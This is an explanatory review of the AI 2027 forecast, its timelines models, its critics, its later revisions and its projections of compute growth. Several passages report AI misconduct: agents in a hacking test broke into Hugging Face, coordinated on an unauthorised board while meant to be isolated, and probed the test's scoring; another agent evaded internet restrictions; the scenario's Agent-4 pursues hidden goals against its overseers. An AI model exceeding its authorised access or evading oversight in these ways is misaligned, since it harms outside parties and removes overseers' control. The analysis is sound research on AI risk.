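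The goals forecast considers what goals an advanced AI might develop. The AI might follow its written instructions, seek whatever its trainers reward, or keep pursuing things that were useful during training, such as knowledge and influence. The story adopts a version of the last possibility for Agent-4. The forecast says researchers have no consensus on this. A reader who rejects its guess can accept every date in the story and still doubt that the AI would kill anyone.

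The take-off forecast covers the period after AI can do all of the company's coding. It centers on a multiplier, *m*, for how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to extra compute, which AI does not speed up. Overall progress is therefore (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as normal, or 5.5 times as fast when *m* is 10.

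AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to get there from the previous one, then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. It places a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a vastly better one in November and superintelligence in December. If AI made algorithmic progress about 10 times faster on average between March and August, those five months would contain about four years of progress at the old pace. AI 2027 states that the whole process could plausibly go five times slower or faster. Five times slower would stretch the nine months from coder to superintelligence to almost four years, ending in December 2030. Nobody has data on how long people would take to build a superhuman researcher unaided, so this part of the work depends on judgement more than any other.

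### Dating the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to date the first milestone. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, thirty times faster. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run thirty copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. They built two models, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates for the second.

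The first model extends the trend in METR's time horizons. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post from the AI Futures Project, favors straight lines on graphs, at least as a starting point. The model's line starts at 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, after weighing the seven months METR had found since 2019 against a faster recent rate of 3.5 months.

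Next they estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half of working time. Lifland chose ten years, with a range of one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on a company's real work if top experts set the human times, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its testers are slower than top experts.

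The last big choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay fixed, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Their central estimates give these dates before any other adjustment, counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Fixed 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
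|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the finish line shifts the forecast by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. In the latter case, moving the finish line from ten years to an absurd 1,200 years adds only four more months.

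They then added about four months for making the coder fast and cheap, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and shortened the wait because AI would already be helping with research. A computer picked a value for each uncertain quantity from its range and repeated this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates.

### From benchmark to real work

Lifland puts more weight on the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans given eight hours per task; a curve through past scores pointed to 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to close. These are their median estimates:

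| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, no automatic scoring | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to the company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
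| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch and Lifland disagreed most about scoring. On RE-Bench, AI agents can check their score at any time, and they did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. A programmer at an AI company usually has no running score to consult. FutureSearch therefore expected agents to take a year and a half to learn to work without one, while Lifland expected six months. METR later found that models did badly on open-ended work, which suggests that FutureSearch was right to worry about this gap, but the finding doesn't show how many months agents would need to close it.

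*Comments on AI 2027* objected to the whole approach because people have a poor record of guessing what a job requires, and they discover new gaps each time AI closes the known ones. A response accepted that history but argued that earlier tests had been much further from real programming. The row for "anything overlooked" is meant to cover these undiscovered gaps, and FutureSearch's estimate for it is almost five times Jurkovic's.

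### The most likely year

The forecasters then adjusted the results for events outside the models, such as wars and regulation. FutureSearch's forecasters explain in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that they added about a year because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, or the companies might not put coding first. The April 2025 medians, with 80% ranges, were:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
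|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmark-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

These ranges are lopsided because a superhuman coder could arrive far in the future but cannot arrive in the past. In a lopsided distribution, most of the probability can fall after the most likely year. In Lifland's benchmark-and-gaps model, for instance, 2027 was the most likely year but the median was December 2028.

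The title gives the year that the authors, at publication, thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. A footnote to the original story says that their median date was somewhat later and that the story shows "something like our mode", meaning the most likely year. In November 2025 they added a note saying the same to the top of the website "to prevent misunderstandings". In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, 2027 was no longer any author's median. However, the authors described the speed of events within 2027 as roughly their median guess.

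Many readers took the title as a prediction that AI would probably take off in 2027. They had reason to, since the authors called the scenario their "best guess", wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", and put the qualification in a footnote. Lifland's overall forecast gave a superhuman coder less than an even chance of existing by the end of 2027, so anyone who planned on that as the likely outcome was assuming more than he believed.

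### Why shrinking doublings reach infinity

The shrinking curve has a strange mathematical property. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.645, and so on. After *n* doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* approaches zero, so the total cannot exceed 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The first ten doublings take 29.3 months, the next ten take 10.2 and the ten after that take 3.6. The infinitely many remaining doublings take 1.9 months in total. If the first doubling starts in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

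Any fixed rate of shrinkage has the same effect. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a share *a*, the horizon reaches infinity after *T*/*a* months. With *a* at 5% that happens in September 2032, and with *a* at 15% in September 2027. A small change in *a*, which nobody can measure well, therefore moves the date by five years.

A forecaster could still use the curve for a few years, as an engineer might use a formula that works only within a certain range. One argument for the curve is that going from one-month projects to two-month projects may take few new skills, whereas going from one day to two may involve learning to plan. An AI that could do everything people do might also have no task length at which it reliably failed.

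### titotal's critique

The most thorough challenge to the timelines work was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who examined the code as well as the text. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out.

titotal's first complaint was that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen one curve from an unlimited number that grow faster than an exponential, and had barely justified it. They set the shrinkage at exactly 10% in every simulation, with no allowance for error. titotal doubted that long projects are easier than they look, since a beginner can copy a week's work from online tutorials but a year-long project takes experience. There are also far more short examples for an AI to learn from. (titotal slightly overstates what the curve implies, saying that going from one month to two would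 be 60% easier than going from one day to two. By the same arithmetic it would take about 60% as long, which makes it 40% easier.)

The second complaint was that the starting point hardly mattered. A Reddit user had changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings further back, which would add more than thirteen years if each doubling took 4.5 months. If each doubling is faster than the last, reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon takes only eight months longer. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, since it changes so little when its main measurement is wrong by a factor of 60 billion. The test is less damaging to the model as a whole, because the simulations with fixed doubling times did respond, and the median moved to 2035.

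Lifland answered that the two assumptions are linked, because a forecaster who believed that AI could handle only nanosecond tasks should also think it much less likely that doublings had already begun to shrink. In his revised model, which he dated May 2025, the chance of shrinkage starts low and rises as horizons get longer. A quarter of the simulations begin with shrinking doublings, down from 45%. He also let the rate of shrinkage vary, which moved the median by one month.

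titotal's third complaint was that the authors had not validated their curves against past data. The fixed 4.5-month version is plainly no description of history. Run back six years from 15 minutes, it gives a horizon of about a hundredth of a second in early 2019, whereas the long-run trend of 7.5 months at 80% success gives about one second. The shrinking curve does much better, at 1.7 seconds. But that does not show that it is right about the future, because, as titotal argued, many different curves fit the same few points and then diverge by years. The model also adds research speed-ups on top of either curve, so its full forecast needs a separate test.

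Reviewers disagreed about how much this matters. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* described having already set the chance of shrinking doublings to about zero when experimenting with the code, but still saw a use for imperfect models. titotal held that a model needs either strong reasons behind it or a good fit with data before anyone bases decisions on it, and thought this one had neither. That is a fair standard for forecasting the date of a superhuman coder, but an official deciding whether to ask companies about their unreleased models needs only a reason to think the date could be soon.

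### What the authors corrected

The authors accepted several of titotal's points. They dropped their argument that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it supported the curve, because the shrinking delay suggested that progress had been slower than it looked. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of their model, and replaced the version on the website in December 2025. They also conceded that their RE-Bench forecast fitted poorly with their time-horizon forecast, and that the second model might be better without the RE-Bench forecast.

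Lifland's own revision made a larger difference. Its biggest change was to assume that research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, which added 13 months to the time-horizon model's median. In total, the revision moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding mistake in their estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In their example, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 once it is a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The mistake shifted the median by about nine months. All of these corrections made the forecasts later, and outsiders could suggest some of them because the authors had published their code, which few scenario writers do.

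### A single model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and take-off forecasts with one model. The model's first milestone is an automated coder, which is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require as much speed or as many copies. The new model gave later dates than the original forecasts, and the project has since revised those dates.

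The main change is that the time horizon now grows with "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The old curve depended only on the date, so horizons kept doubling however much companies spent. Algorithms improve when researchers, human or AI, have ideas and enough chips to test them, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Slower investment therefore slows the horizon's growth. The same equations also cover the period after the automated coder arrives, as AI gradually takes over choosing which experiments to run.

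With the new model, a forecaster can still assume that each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before, which makes the horizon infinite at some finite amount of effective compute. But a company has to pay for the compute and find the algorithms to reach that amount, so two numbers no longer fix the date in advance.

The time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder is still a matter of judgement. In an update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. A reader commenting on the project's blog suggested an upper limit, reasoning that a software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual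 engineering in a career, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman.

### AI as a normal technology

titotal attacked the calculations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a different picture of how AI changes the world in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in the same month as AI 2027. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that people will adopt AI over decades and can stay in control of it.

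Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took about forty years. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it.

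This is a strong objection to the later parts of AI 2027, in which factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The 2016 panel made a similar mistake when it expected driverless cars to transform cities by 2030. The objection is weaker against the events of 2027, which take place mostly inside one company. OpenBrain does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt Agent-3, because it uses Agent-3 itself. To rule out these events, Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to show that AI research has similar bottlenecks. They do expect some, such as the need to learn from real-world use, and AI 2027 accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research. The two sides disagree about how much such bottlenecks would slow it.

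In July 2025, Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that AI was already spreading faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, because people in serious jobs were using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. He also doubted that monitoring and other controls would be enough if an AI was much more capable than the people overseeing it and did not share their aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think that situation is avoidable because people can decide how much power to give an AI, however capable it is.

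Members of both teams then wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger form of general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed about how likely that was, but shared several recommendations, including that companies be more open about their systems and that governments watch for a company secretly using AI to accelerate its own research.

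## How AI 2027 was used and how it has fared

AI 2027 reached the vice president of the United States within weeks of its publication. In a May 2025 interview, JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025, on Metacast). Vance didn't name the paper, but the guest was Kokotajlo.

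That may be why news reports differ on whether Vance read AI 2027. tportal's Croatian article *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, relaying the *Washington Post*, reports that he admitted reading it and was seriously worried. Antena 3's Romanian article *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying the *Guardian*, reports only that he seemed to refer to it.

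### Attention and decisions

Showing that an official read a scenario is much easier than showing that it changed the official's decisions. The latter requires knowing what the official planned beforehand, what they did afterwards, and why.

Vance's public statements before and after AI 2027 came out allow a rough comparison. In February 2025, two months before its release, he told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In the May interview, Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy. In September, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his unease about some uses of AI with the administration's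 support for deregulation and new data centres.

There is good evidence that AI 2027 got Vance's attention, but no evidence here that it changed what he did. It may not even have pushed him towards caution. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rival is only two months behind when the committee has to vote. A reader could conclude that America should slow down together with China, or that it should build a bigger lead first.

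AI 2027's influence on other forecasters is easier to see. 80,000 Hours listed one of the AI Futures Project's updates among the sources for its podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, and Naam uses AI 2027 as the forecast to improve on.

Newspapers mostly covered the dates. In January 2026, after the project had pushed its forecasts later, Antena 3 ran a headline saying that the end would come later. The article put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. It also said AI would kill everyone by the mid-2030s, although AI 2027 itself says mid-2030. In the same article, Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and prominent critic of AI companies, dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed. By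 April the forecasts had moved earlier again, so an official who relied on the January coverage would have had outdated forecasts within three months.

### How the authors kept score

On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted speed.

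The overall result was about 65%, but it depended on how the authors averaged the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would count only once, and this gave between 58% and 66%. They argued that the main uncertainty is how capable a model becomes with a given amount of compute, not how much compute companies buy. They were grading their own work, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the method that gave lower scores.

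| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |

The 80% time horizon was also on schedule. It advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph that the AI 2027 team had shared widely.

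The weakest result, 17%, was for AI's effect on the speed of AI research. One of AI 2027's authors explained why in a reply to a reader on the blog Second Thoughts. The team wrote AI 2027 before METR published a trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The team later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so almost no progress showed up on the original scale. The low score mostly reflects a bad starting estimate, but that error still matters because a scenario that starts too far ahead will reach later events too early.

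The AI 2027 team also reviewed the story's text. They thought it correctly described AI agents as impressive but unreliable and struggling to attract ordinary users. They thought it overstated OpenBrain's lead over other companies, which is three to nine months in the story. They put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A company with almost no lead has less room to slow down alone, which OpenBrain does in the second ending. The team gave themselves little credit for describing a written specification of how a model should behave, because companies already had these when AI 2027 came out.

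### From 65% to 75%

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of actual progress to roughly 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. At that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, rather than in early 2028 as it would at 60%.

The test changed between the 65% and 75% figures, so the increase should not be read as a measured acceleration. The later assessment dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, which would tend to raise the score. It also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly done well, and that would tend to lower the score. It added separate estimates of how much AI speeds up research with public models and with the companies' internal ones. The range is wide because the result still depends on the choice of measures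 and averages.

The AI Futures Project thought AI 2027's account of early 2026, about AI taking over coding, had been accurate. It considered the account of mid-2026 "more of a miss" because China had apparently not merged its AI companies or made computing power a top priority. Some details still held up. By one measure, Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story, and 12% still seemed a reasonable guess for China's share of computing power. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the group suspected it had chosen a poor survey question to measure this.

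Outsiders can check some of AI 2027's predictions for 2026. The scenario gave the leading company $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are right, OpenAI has more revenue than the scenario predicted but a much lower valuation.

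The time horizon forecast looks worse than it did in February. The same typical run of the forecasting model reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at 80% success by the end of 2026. In September, 80,000 Hours put the best models at three hours, more than five doublings short of that forecast. We would expect such a gap if the forecast fit the early data well but progress didn't speed up on schedule.

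Naam gives a harsher assessment based on company data. He estimates that AI completes research tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and concludes that AI 2027 overstated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold. Part of that gap arises because METR's human times come from newcomers, and an expert can be up to ten times faster. Naam credits AI 2027 with warning about this, but it still leaves a more than tenfold gap unexplained.

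The AI 2027 predictions that scored well were mostly about money and hardware, which anyone can check. The speed-up of AI research matters more to the plot than any of these, but the authors had to estimate it themselves.

### The dates move back, then forward

The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts during 2025 and shortened them during 2026. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, as AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported. In August the method changed more than the dates, which moved slightly.

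The authors had become unhappy with time horizons as the main basis for a date, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. They now gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the authors assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift today is *u*, the excess doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is

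*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift's excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The weak point is *u*, because Kokotajlo's choice of 2, though reasonable, is a compromise between two sources he doesn't trust. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would push the date back to spring 2030. He discounted the employees' answers because people at an AI company probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's figure because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to join a study that might forbid them to use it.

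The authors were somewhat reassured that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates, but they admitted that they might have chosen the inputs with their existing views in mind.

AI 2027 clarified in August what its dates mean. Some of the forecasts had allowed for regulation and other deliberate delays, and some had not. From then on, all of them assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed. The dates are therefore estimates of when something could happen if nobody intervened. If governments or companies slow development, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

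### The November revision

The forecasts changed much more sharply on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The update defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

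The main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures team converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which it judged to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline.

This result is surprising given the August grade. The team had been saying that events were moving more slowly than in the story, and the speed-up of research had been the measure that fared worst, but three months later it was ahead of schedule. Either AI's contribution jumped in 2026 or the earlier estimates were too low. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The team could not say with confidence what had gone wrong, and it warned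 that it had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the new date. METR's range is wide, and its low end implies little acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the report's conclusion but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress, which is what a reader would most want to check. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

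OpenAI's data are also more mixed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents had been doing less work than the people. But agents rarely did high-level planning. In OpenAI's November figures, they succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company could double its speed with agents like these, but it would still need people to direct them.

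In February the authors guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with confidence whether a take-off would begin in 2027. It is still hard, and policymakers should take the November forecast seriously as a warning that a take-off could be close, without treating 2027 as settled.

### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, reached a very different answer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median forecast for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

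Most of the gap between the panel's 2050 and Kokotajlo's mid-2028 exists because the dates are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's date is for an automated coder that can replace programmers at one AI company, while the panel's AI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judges, therapists and diplomats. The panel's dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so someone who held both median views would see only a 40% chance of it by 2050.

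The AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work is a fairer comparison, and on this the two groups do disagree, by about twenty years. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect the panel's date to move earlier, though AI has looked better on benchmarks than in real work.

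### The plot beside the events of 2026

Several events of 2026 resemble scenes in AI 2027. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

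The real agents showed some of the abilities that Agent-2 and Agent-4 have in the story's 2027. But METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, whereas Agent-4 has long-term plans of its own. The real agents were also easier to catch. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI then paused some of its training while it improved security and monitoring, as Help Net Security reported. One pause lasted two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Pausing to fix a security system resembles the slowdown ending but is a much smaller change. In that ending, government officials share in the decision and researchers replace the model altogether.

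On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. In AI 2027, OpenBrain also withholds Agent-2 from the public but keeps using it for research, which is the source of the danger in the story. An official who hears that a company has cancelled a release should ask whether its own staff are still using the model.

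The next day President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In AI 2027, by contrast, a committee can stop a company from using its best model, and the president can force companies to sell their chips. The summer's break-ins and pauses are enough to explain the accord, so there is no need to credit AI 2027 with it.

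These resemblances are weaker evidence for AI 2027 than they seem. The story contains hundreds of events, so a reader who looks for matches will find some, and nobody set a rule in advance for what would count as a miss. Lifland told AXRP that the advantage of a detailed story is that it gives people specific claims to examine, but matching by theme doesn't test those claims.

A correct prediction is weaker evidence for AI 2027 if other views also predicted the event. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an official thinks AI 2027 and a slower picture of AI are equally likely. If a serious AI break-in by 2026 had a 90% chance under AI 2027 and a 60% chance under the slower picture, seeing one should raise the official's confidence in AI 2027 only from 50% to 60%. A measured result that had a 60% chance under AI 2027 and a 10% chance under the slower picture should raise it from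 50% to about 86%. Break-ins were not unique to AI 2027. Steinhardt's 2023 cyberattack story also had copies of a model attacking computers outside their target, and it did not depend on AI 2027's timetable.

A prediction with a date and a number can still be a weak test of AI 2027. The revenue prediction was close, but someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can easily accept that companies will pay a lot for it. The speed-up of AI research is a better test because the two sides expect different results. If the speed-up keeps increasing at several companies through 2027, and outsiders can see the data, that would support AI 2027 far more than another break-in would.

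### A plan for 2040

On 9 July 2026, the same team published a new scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). They present it as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", which should prevent the confusion that surrounded AI 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* doesn't claim that this will happen, only that it is plausible enough to aim for.

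The delay is meant to give researchers time to develop better safety methods and governments time to agree on rules. According to tportal, the plan would also make AI companies give the public access to advanced models they now use only for internal testing. Kokotajlo expects companies to dislike this. He also expects a president to panic about AI one day, and he wants people to be discussing the plan before then. That is a modest and realistic use for a scenario, since officials in a crisis tend to choose among existing proposals.

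The team's November forecast has already cast doubt on the plan's timeline. The plan assumes superintelligence arrives in 2030, but if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, governments have perhaps a year to negotiate, which is less time than the plan allows. Lifland and colleagues responded by calling for an industry-wide pause first and the international agreement afterward.

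## Epoch AI's extrapolation to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, has almost no plot, unlike *AI 2027*, which includes a theft, a whistleblower and a vote. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI models, chips and test scores. Its staff extended long-running trends to 2030 to estimate what companies would be spending on AI by then and what their models could do. In this future, the only people whose choices matter much are investors, who continue to invest in AI.

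Google DeepMind commissioned the report. Epoch AI states that the views and conclusions are the authors' own and not necessarily Google DeepMind's, but a client can also influence which questions a report covers. Epoch AI focused on what AI could do for science, and Google DeepMind has well-known systems in two of the report's four fields, molecular biology and weather forecasting. The focus is defensible because several AI companies have made science a goal. Most of the numbers are also easy to check.

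### How far training could grow

The physical limits come from an earlier study, which the OECD also used for its own trajectories. Sevilla and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, asked whether training compute for the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year. The largest runs in 2024 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so six more years of growth would give

5 × 10^25 × 4^6 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

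That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2, whose writing was rudimentary, to GPT-4. The team then estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. It counted chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | One company could gather 2 to 45 gigawatts across several sites |
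| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents would be available for training |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Text, images and video are finite |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Chips must process batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time |

The target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lies within or below each of the four ranges, so Epoch AI judged it feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips. The estimate for data was the least certain, with the top of its range more than 3,000 times the bottom, partly because nobody knows how much a model can learn about reasoning from pictures and video. Epoch AI left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would need.

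### One projection worked through

The power figure is the easiest to reproduce. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Counting cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts:

16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 megawatts (MW).

Training Llama took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 is 5,000 times larger. Power should rise by less than that, for three reasons. Chips do about 28% more calculation per watt each year, which makes them roughly four times as efficient after six years. Companies are switching to less precise arithmetic, which doubles efficiency again. And training runs have been getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last three times as long and spread its energy use over that time. The result is

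27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

All American data centres together drew about 20 GW in 2024, most of it for purposes other than AI.

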